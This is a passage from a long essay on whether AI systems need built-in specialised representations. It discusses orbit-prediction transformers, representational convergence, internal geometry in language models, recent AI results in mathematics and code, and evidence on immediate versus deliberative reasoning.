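In *From Kepler to Newton*, Stanford researchers Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more specific explanation for the failure. The orbit network received positions as tokens rather than numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the earth and the sun, into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. A coordinate of 1.00 falls into bin 3,570 and one of 1.02 into bin 3,571. Before training, the network's vectors for these two bins are random, so they are no more alike than the vectors for two arbitrary words. The network has to learn from the data that the bins are neighbours.

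The network learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in its token vectors that tracked the true coordinate. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Points on a circular orbit became four blurry clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can hardly calculate from such rough coordinates.

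In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. With twice as many bins, the network needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the vectors longer hardly helped beyond about eight dimensions.

Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map, but it makes long forecasts unstable. The network feeds its own predictions back in, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates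 beat bins at every dataset size they tried. This fits the earlier finding that attention in a plain transformer for molecules came to mirror the distance law in its data, since that network also received coordinates as numbers.

The improved network learned different things depending on how many past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues searched its internal vectors for the gravitational force and for the parameters that define an ellipse, such as its length and width.

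| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler would. With only two positions, it calculated forces, as Newton would. Two are enough because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

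r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³

where GM is the strength of the sun's pull. Suppose GM is 1, the time step is 0.2, and the planet is at (1, 0) after being at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would move on to (1.020, 0.199). The last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199) and keeps the planet on its circle. A network that already has two positions lacks only the force.

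None of the three changes contains anything about gravity. Many physical systems vary smoothly in space, and in many of them the near future depends only on the recent past. Building in these properties assumes much less than building in a formula for attraction, and is much closer to what Sutton would allow. But people still made the choices, and Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because they knew the form of Newton's law. Longer windows gave lower errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so selecting for prediction alone would have favoured a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one.

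The Newtonian result also relies on every orbit in Liu and colleagues' dataset having the same GM, whereas Vafa and colleagues' suns ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly an unfamiliar sun pulls. Liu and colleagues also looked for forces inside the network but didn't test whether it could use them on a new task. They speculate that a network that calculates forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

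### Do capable models come to represent the world alike?

If general learning tends to find the real structure of a domain, networks trained on different kinds of data and for different goals should end up alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening, and that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

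They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some training methods give two observations similar vectors when they tend to occur together. At the optimum, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the pictures would occur together exactly as often as the descriptions. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would then learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, however, and Huh and colleagues admit that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

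"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured convergence between vision and language models using photographs and their captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, it found the ten photographs that a vision model placed nearest to the photograph and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those photographs. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten.

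Most of that agreement is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be almost any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs, and the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. Pairs of vision models still agreed in the larger test. The paper also found that newer language models had stopped becoming more like vision models.

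Later studies disagree about that trend, but not about how far apart the two kinds of model are. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still match each other much less closely than models of the same kind do. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for network size, which can inflate similarity scores. After this correction, the evidence for overall convergence disappears, but models still represent the same items as close neighbours. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that scale won't fix this because the mismatch lies in the data. They also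 found fewer failures in models whose visual and language parts were better aligned, so the mismatch may contribute to the visual mistakes described earlier.

The hypothesis has stronger support in science, where different kinds of input can describe the same object almost completely. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which received three-dimensional coordinates and others strings of characters. The representations of string-based and coordinate-based molecule models were more alike than those of language and vision models. For proteins, the similarity between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice as strong as it was for molecules. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones also had representations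 more similar to those of the best model.

Shared training data is a simpler explanation for some of this similarity. Models trained on the same data had more similar representations than models with the same design trained on different data. For example, one eSEN, an equivariant network, resembled a different architecture trained on the same materials more than it resembled another eSEN trained on other materials. The best model's training data also included that popular dataset, so other models' representations may have become more similar to the best model's partly because they had learned from the same examples.

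Models can also have similar representations because they lack the same information. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave models trained on materials a set of large, unfamiliar molecules, almost all of the models performed poorly but represented the molecules in nearly the same way, because they had discarded the information that mattered. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similar responses to inputs don't establish what either of two systems represents. It recommends studying how a system uses its representation in a task, which is closer to what Vafa and colleagues did.

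### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also produce identical outputs while differing completely inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so plotting a single neuron's output at every pixel gives another picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program bred new ones from them by mutation. In one lineage, the images became left-right symmetrical early on and much later came to show a skull.

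Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the skull network, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' images are nearly identical. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the inner patterns are disorderly, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but doing so in the trained network smears the picture.

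They call the second kind of organisation a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces handle what should be one idea, as when different pieces handle the two halves of a face. It is entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, even in large models.

The evidence that large models have fractured representations is much weaker than the evidence from the skull. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, which suggests that it didn't use the same procedure for both sums. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage can hide a fracture without repairing it, as in the skull, where every pixel is correct. That is possible, but then good behaviour can hardly count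 against the hypothesis. They also expected fractures to do the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is sparse. That is hard to reconcile with the progress AI has since made on open problems in mathematics.

Reproducing the skull is also an unusual task. The trained network saw every pixel of one picture and had no new cases to predict, so learning the symmetry would not have helped it. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical. By contrast, Picbreeder's visitors had, over many generations, favoured images that varied in appealing ways.

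Two later studies tested whether a tidier representation has practical benefits. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built a network by hand in which a single weight can change the slope of both sides. They then repeatedly trained it on the right half alone, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one. The hand-built network preserved the left half much better than networks trained from scratch did. Evolved picture networks had a similar advantage. The benefit depended on small changes that fitted the existing structure, and a large jump in slope could break the symmetry.

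Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found a way to encourage regular internal activity during ordinary training. A second network compresses and reconstructs the first network's activity, and the first network's training score improves when this is easy. They tested the method on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. A plain transformer learned its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the second network, it typically solved new problems in about a twelfth as many steps. That count leaves out the computation for the second network, and nobody yet knows how well the method works in large models. But the preference for regular activity is generic, like the changes that helped with orbits, and builds in no knowledge of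 arithmetic.

Large networks already have partly factored representations. In a well-factored vision encoder, the vector for a red square is roughly a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examined widely used encoders, including SigLIP and DINO, and found that those closer to this ideal were better at recognising new combinations of familiar features. Large models therefore seem to differ in how well factored their representations are, and the differences matter for transfer.

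### Helices and curves inside language models

Researchers have also found neat, useful geometry in language models that nobody designed for the task. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT examined how three mid-sized models add whole numbers below 100. The vectors for these numbers lie approximately on a helix, or several helices combined. One part of the vector grows steadily with the number a, while other parts go round in circles:

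cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, so it records the last digit. Adding a number then means rotating around the circle. In 36 + 59, for example, the last digits 6 and 9 correspond to angles of 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. That is one full turn plus 180°, the angle for 5, which is the last digit of 95. The other components help determine the rest of the answer.

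A pattern found in a network may play no part in its calculations, so Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal vector for a number with an artificial one built from the fitted helix. The model's answers changed nearly as much as when they substituted a real vector. The helix was therefore part of how the models added, although it didn't explain everything they did.

The same year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line, and because it receives tokens rather than characters, it must keep a running count of characters. It represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. On a short straight line, neighbouring counts such as 40 and 41 would be almost impossible to tell apart. The winding curve separates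 them without needing a dimension for each count. Attention heads then rotate this curve to line up with another that represents the line width, which makes it easy to detect that the end of the line is near.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count inside the model, which changed where the model broke the line. They could disrupt the count by inserting certain characters that have a special meaning in computer code, creating a kind of optical illusion. General training by itself produced something like a small native modality, a sense of how much room is left on a line, built from token lengths.

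A network can have a unified representation of a domain and still calculate it in a fractured way. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But Kumar and colleagues point to a later analysis suggesting that the network updates this representation using many local rules. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, whereas a person would use one rule for every line on the board.

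The same ambiguity arises in arithmetic. As evidence of heuristics, Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the size of the answer. But a rough size and an exact last digit together determine the sum, and the helix contains both. Whether this method is a collection of heuristics or a sensible algorithm depends on whether the model uses it for every sum, which an intervention on a few prompts can't establish.

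### When good prediction is good evidence

Good predictions are evidence only that a network represents what it needs to make them. In Othello, two different boards can allow the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues' networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but they tended to treat such boards alike. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but the correct legal moves.

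Even this partial representation was useful. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. But by their probe, the earlier training had not brought the transformer closer to the true board. Its score for treating identical boards consistently was about 0.70 with or without that training, and its score for separating different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The fall may partly reflect an odd test, since the probe labels boards at random and can penalise a network for sensibly treating similar boards alike. This explains less well why the transformer treated identical boards inconsistently.

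Accuracy on new cases is stronger evidence, as long as shortcuts fail on them. The division network answered its training problems perfectly for tens of thousands of steps while getting almost every new one wrong, so its later success on new problems meant something had changed inside it. But new cases from the same source may all share a regularity that lets a shortcut work, which is how the Go programs' blind spot for large rings stayed hidden. Similarly, an ellipse fits every orbit around a single sun, so perfect accuracy on a million more such orbits would not distinguish Kepler's account from Newton's. Orbits around two suns would distinguish them, because the paths are no longer ellipses but Newton's account can still predict them by adding the two pulls.

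Kepler's representation would be good enough for a machine that only had to forecast ordinary orbits, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it was the more accurate one. But the advantage that matters for the superintelligence argument is intuition that carries over to unfamiliar cases, where the choice of design may have more influence than it first appears. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models represented familiar materials most similarly when they shared training data, whatever their architecture. On unfamiliar molecules, the models' representations grouped by architecture instead.

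## Have general models surpassed people in mathematics and code without built-in modules?

An open problem in mathematics is a stricter test of unfamiliar cases than an orbit around two suns, because there is no known answer for a model to copy. In 2024 the strongest AI systems for mathematics included parts that engineers had designed for the subject. By the end of 2026, general language models had settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, and general models also dominated programming. But these models can write millions of words before they answer, so their results alone don't show that they have better intuition than people, since they may just deliberate better.

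### From symbolic engines to ordinary prose

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues introduced in January 2024, proves theorems about points, lines and circles using a symbolic engine and a small language model. The engine applies human-written rules of geometry, plus algebra for angles, ratios and distances, to work out everything that follows from a diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, the language model suggests a new point. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, for example, the model adds the midpoint of the third side. The engine then finds that the midpoint splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides.

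On 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with hand-written rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the language model, close to the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. Replacing hand-written hints with learned ones therefore gave a large gain, but the language model still depended on the hand-built engine, which had generated its 100 million synthetic training examples and worked with it to solve the problems.

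AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, covers more of mathematics. It works in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A network suggests the next step, a search like AlphaZero's explores the possibilities, and Lean confirms when a proof is complete. DeepMind had another language model translate a huge number of ordinary problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

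A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with proofs written in English. According to a forum post in the Lean community archive (2025), OpenAI's model worked without tools, internet access or Lean, and had about as much time as the students. The symbolic engine and the formal language had been the best way to produce olympiad proofs for only about 18 months.

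The newer models are general in design, but their training may still be specialised. Developers train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which are common in mathematics. Brooks would say that some of the specialisation has moved into the training data. The models also use Lean differently. AlphaProof searched for proofs inside Lean, while the models of 2026 mostly reason in prose and then use Lean to check the result.

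### An exotic sphere in four dimensions

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because it takes two coordinates to give a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the analogous surface in five-dimensional space. Nobody can picture it, so the result is the strongest case so far of a machine settling a question about a space people have no innate sense of.

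The conjecture concerns two ways for spaces to be the same. They are topologically the same if their points can be matched one to one by a rule that is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such rule is also smooth in both directions, with no corners or infinite slopes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which matches the points of one line to those of another. It is smooth and its inverse is continuous, but the inverse isn't smooth because it has a vertical tangent at zero. The two lines are still smoothly the same, because the rule y = x is smooth in both directions. To show that two spaces are smoothly different, someone has to prove that no such rule exists.

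In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with the general character of a sphere is topologically a sphere. According to the smooth conjecture, any such space is also smoothly a sphere. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, would refute the conjecture.

Since nobody can try infinitely many rules, topologists use invariants. An invariant is a quantity that must agree for two spaces if they are smoothly the same, so any disagreement shows that no rule works. *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the two kinds the model used. One comes from Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. For the standard sphere, it gives an algebraic structure with one independent element. For the model's spaces, adding pairs of oppositely oriented doughnut-shaped surfaces increases the number of independent elements without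 limit.

The other kind counts solutions to equations from mathematical physics, called nonabelian monopoles. The model also used these to calculate an exotic sphere's Yamabe invariant, which roughly measures how positively curved a space can be. The result was −8√2π, or about −35.5, compared with 8√6π, or about 61.6, for the standard sphere.

People had supplied these tools and even the basic plan. In *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture*, Freedman, Gompf and colleagues (2010) pointed out that Khovanov homology might detect a counterexample and ran computer calculations on candidate spaces. They had finished two without finding a counterexample when another topologist proved that all the candidates in the family were ordinary spheres. Topologists later used an extension of Khovanov homology to distinguish other compact four-dimensional spaces. The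 model contributed spaces that work, a theory of how the invariant behaves when spaces are glued together, and the proofs. OpenAI has not disclosed which model it was or how much computation it used.

The Lean proof covers only the statement that the conjecture is false. It follows the monopole route, so it doesn't check the argument from Khovanov homology. It also leaves out the exact Yamabe value and another paper's construction of infinitely many exotic spheres. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted about 328,000 lines in the downloaded Lean files and found that the formal statement follows the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. A public build took 74 minutes, and Lean accepted the proof with no gaps and no axioms beyond its usual ones.

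Invariants are useful because they turn a question about shape into algebra. Human topologists rely on them because people can't visualize four dimensions. The model has therefore gone further than people in studying a space they can't picture, but it used the kind of method people developed to work without picturing it. We can't tell from its success whether it has a native sense of four-dimensional space.

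### A proof too long to read

Two weeks earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

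People played a much larger part in this result than in most of OpenAI's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting before moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises reporting that the work took months of repeated, expert-guided effort.

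The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, about 50 times as many as in the files for the exotic sphere. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take over a year to read at a page a minute for ten hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof anyway. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

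The length of a proof that no person can take in suggests that Claude didn't see the answer at a glance, though such a proof also sounds like the work of Bostrom's quality superintelligence. A good representation often shortens an argument, as binary does for divisibility by eight, so if Claude had a native sense for prime numbers, we might expect a shorter proof. This is weak evidence, because some theorems may have no short proof in any terms that people or machines could find.

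### Did code need a codic cortex?

Engineers came closest to testing Yudkowsky's hand-designed sense for code with a series of networks that received a program's structure as well as its text.

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest, and a data-flow graph shows where each value comes from. In the line "total = price × quantity", the graph has arrows from "price" and "quantity" to "total". Renaming the variables changes the text but leaves the arrows the same, so the graph provides part of the invariance that Yudkowsky wanted. In 2018 Uri Alon and colleagues introduced code2vec, which represented code by paths through its syntax tree. In 2020 Daya Guo and colleagues introduced GraphCodeBERT, a transformer with data-flow graphs built into its input and attention.

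GraphCodeBERT was better than CodeBERT, a similar model without a graph, at finding the right piece of code for an English description. Each search scored 1 if the right piece came first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. Averaged over six programming languages, CodeBERT scored 0.693 and GraphCodeBERT 0.713. Guo and colleagues also found that syntax trees were less useful than data flow and lowered the score on short programs.

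That small lead disappeared in 2021, when Wasi Ahmad and colleagues trained PLBART on plain sequences of code and text. When translating functions from Java to C#, PLBART produced an exact match 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for GraphCodeBERT. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PLBART had learned to write code during its first stage of training, while GraphCodeBERT had learned only to read it.

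The same year, Sajad Norouzi, Keyi Tang and Yanshuai Cao ran a cleaner test of whether a generic transformer could turn English into code without generating a syntax tree. Researchers had thought that the small datasets for this task made built-in knowledge necessary. The team gave the transformer extra code from the web that had no English descriptions, and it matched the reference answer exactly on 81% of a standard test, slightly better than the best tree-based systems. This illustrates Welling's principle, since plentiful data had made the constraint unnecessary. The data was also easy to get, because programmers had already published it for other purposes.

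Codex, also from 2021, is a GPT model that Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained on public Python code. It solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Its only notable feature designed for code was a set of extra tokens for runs of spaces, which Python uses to mark structure. These reduced the number of tokens needed to represent a program by about 30%.

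Later models moved from short functions to whole projects. When Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in Python projects, in 2023, the best model fixed 2% of the bugs. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81% on a more reliable subset of the test. Some of that gain may reflect memory. In one check, models could often name the file with the bug from the report alone, but did so less well for projects outside the test. Models could not have memorised the Lean proofs of 2026, though. For those, general models wrote hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code, and the checker would have rejected the result if one step had been wrong.

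Hand-designed encoders for code therefore lost to general models, much as Sutton would predict. The idea that a model needs a sense for code may still be right, because networks trained on plain text develop some of the structure that people built into those encoders. In 2022 José Antonio Hernández López and colleagues recovered syntax trees from the internal vectors of several code models, most accurately from the middle layers.

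Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested whether a transformer trained on code learns what programs mean as well as their syntax. They trained it on programs that steer a robot around a grid, without showing it the robot's intermediate positions. As training went on, a small second network became better at reading those positions from the transformer's internal vectors. It did worse when trained to read the positions the robot would have reached if some instructions had swapped meanings. So the original meanings were at least partly present in the transformer, not just learned by the second network.

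These representations are still far from Yudkowsky's standard, under which two Fibonacci programs would look alike. In 2025 Anjiang Wei and colleagues gave 19 models pairs of programs and asked whether the two always produce the same output. In the two hardest categories, the best accuracies were 64% and 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The models tended to judge by how similar the programs' text looked, which is the kind of error a codic cortex should prevent. Today's models would very likely score higher.

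On large projects, models search files, write plans, run tests, and read error messages. This also differs from the proposal, because models are still combining abstract reasoning with compilers as people do, only faster and for longer.

### Hours of thinking and thousands of problems

Models that do mathematics rely on deliberation just as heavily. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Nine points in a 3 by 3 square grid give 12 such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than suitably chosen square grids when *n* is large. The model found a better arrangement by using a kind of higher-dimensional grid, whose symmetries put more pairs one unit apart. This isn't clear evidence of an intuition people lack, because the model,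 which OpenAI had trained for general reasoning, first produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens. A language model makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, so by that estimate the average result took millions of passes. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move.

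OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It solved 63% of those completely and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which is evidence against the idea that the model mostly searches for exceptions by brute force. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says an earlier set of ten results cost about $2,000 in tokens altogether. The company had also failed on other major problems then, according to the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A human mathematician would fail on far more than 91% of such problems, but the failures show that the model can't simply recognize which problems it can solve.

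Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of a copy of Claude working on the zeros of the zeta function, on instructions from another copy. It worked for three hours and 34 minutes and used tools 53 times. It found that the approach in its instructions failed, then used the same mathematical object differently to prove something by a method the instructions had not mentioned. Recognising that a failed tool could serve another purpose looks like good judgement, but it came after hours of work that had made the failure clear.

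OpenAI has deliberately encouraged this way of working. When it entered First Proof, a challenge made up of research problems, it described training a model to think continuously for many hours and stay highly confident in its conclusions.

### What models can do without writing anything down

To isolate intuition, researchers ask a model to answer without writing out any reasoning first. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with competition-style mathematics problems, most of them fairly easy. He estimated how long each problem would take a good student. Claude Opus 4.5 was right half the time on problems that would take the student about three and a half minutes, and this length had been doubling roughly every nine months. If that rate continued, the best models would reach about nine minutes by the end of 2026.

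This is progress in immediate judgement, because nobody can solve a three-minute problem at a glance. But it is far from solving open problems that experts have failed to solve for decades. Performance is also rising faster when models can reason in writing. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested the same model on software tasks where it could reason and use tools. The corresponding task length was almost five hours, and it had been doubling about every four months in 2024 and 2025. The tasks are too different for a precise ratio, but most of the recent improvement seems to come from the work models do before answering.

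Greenblatt also found that repeating a problem several times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, even though the copies contained no new information. Each copy gives the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel but adds no layers, so it can't carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

He also tested whether models can combine facts without writing anything before they answer. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. GPT-4 got about 10% of such questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, got about 60%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to about a third when it had to combine three facts.

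The results for reading code are similar. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues asked models to predict the output of short Python functions without running them. GPT-4 was right roughly 70% of the time when it answered immediately and roughly 80% when it traced the steps in writing. So it achieved most of its accuracy on functions of a few lines without written steps, though this is unlikely to hold for a program of 100,000 lines.

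William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems that a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth can solve. Tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps is probably not such a problem, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. Writing out the steps removes this limit, since each new token can build on the last. The need for written reasoning is therefore not always a sign of a poor representation, because even a perfect representation of the cups would not give the answer in a fixed number of steps.

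### Native representations, or language and search instead?

These results may mean that general training produced native representations for mathematics and code. The main argument is that search alone could not have worked. Suppose a proof needs 100 good choices in a row, with no chance to correct mistakes. A model that chooses well 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that chooses well 99% of the time succeeds more than once in three. Real proofs allow backtracking, which makes the difference smaller, but long reasoning still magnifies small improvements in immediate judgement. A model that finds a proof within three hours must be good at telling which steps are promising. Researchers have found curves and helices inside language models, which makes it plausible that some of this skill depends on useful internal geometry.

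The other reading is that language and search made up for the absence of such representations. Human mathematicians spent centuries turning questions about shapes, numbers and programs into text that they could work through line by line. A model trained on most of that text that can make thousands of attempts may go further than they did with the same tools. The exotic sphere fits this reading well, because people devised its invariants and the proof doesn't require picturing the space. The gap between a few minutes of immediate ability and solving problems that stood for decades also fits it well.

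The evidence favours a mixture of the two readings, though the second explains more of the superhuman results. Models have strong intuition, but the part that has clearly improved is their sense of which line of an argument should come next, an intuition about mathematical writing that people also have. An intuition about four-dimensional space itself would be new, and nobody has published good evidence that models have it.

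Experiments could distinguish between the readings. Researchers could give a model descriptions of pairs of four-dimensional spaces, with the answers known but unpublished, and ask for an immediate verdict on whether each pair is smoothly the same. If its verdicts were more accurate than those of topologists who had only a few seconds, and stayed the same when the notation changed, that would be evidence of a native sense. For code, researchers could thoroughly rewrite one copy of a program without changing what it does, and change one character in another copy so that it fails. In a single pass, a model with Yudkowsky's codic cortex should recognize that the rewritten copy still does the same thing and that the other copy is broken.

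OpenAI could also test how success depends on the amount the model writes, by running the model behind its October results on the same problems with limits of no tokens, a thousand, a million and so on. A model with native representations should rank true statements above false ones even with few or no tokens, and should spend little time on routes that lead nowhere. A model that compensates with search should do little better than chance until the limit is high. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems, too few to show how often it tried wrong approaches before it succeeded.

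Finally, researchers could search for internal vectors that represent a space or an algorithm rather than the words describing it, then alter those vectors and check whether the model's next steps change to match. This method worked for the sum of two small numbers and for the squares of an Othello board, but the ideas in a proof about exotic spheres span millions of tokens, and part of the model's representation of the problem may be in the text it has written rather than in the network.

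## Could AI systems build the specialised parts themselves?

A general language model with no built-in intuition for proteins or four-dimensional spaces might gain one without human designers. Its own training could produce specialised parts, or an automated search could find a network design better suited to the subject. The model could also write and train a separate network, or use an existing one. Human design and general learning are therefore not the only two options, because a general system can also build a specialised one.

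Letting AI systems build specialised parts themselves is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. He objects to people building their own discoveries into AI systems, and wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". If a program tried ten thousand designs and selected an elaborate module for protein geometry, this would be consistent with his advice, even if the module were as specialised as anything in AlphaFold 2.

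Yudkowsky's 2002 paper describes a "seed AI", a system able to understand and rewrite its own program. A sense for code would be especially useful to it because it is written in code. It could then improve that sense and add others. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to design the first senses to start this process, while Sutton would leave out hand-designed senses. Both expected the machine to do most of the building.

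In *where the bitter lesson ends*, the programmer geohot (2024) asks how far this reasoning goes. If engineers shouldn't write rules about traffic cones into a self-driving car, why should they write in what human DNA provides, given that evolution was a search too? Evolution shows that a search can produce specialised brains, but it used a vast amount of computation. The practical question is how much a search can find with less computation.

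### What do experts specialise in?

In the experiments on images and text, a mixture-of-experts model developed separate experts for each without being told to. For each token x, the output of such a layer is a weighted sum over the few experts that the router chooses:

output = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

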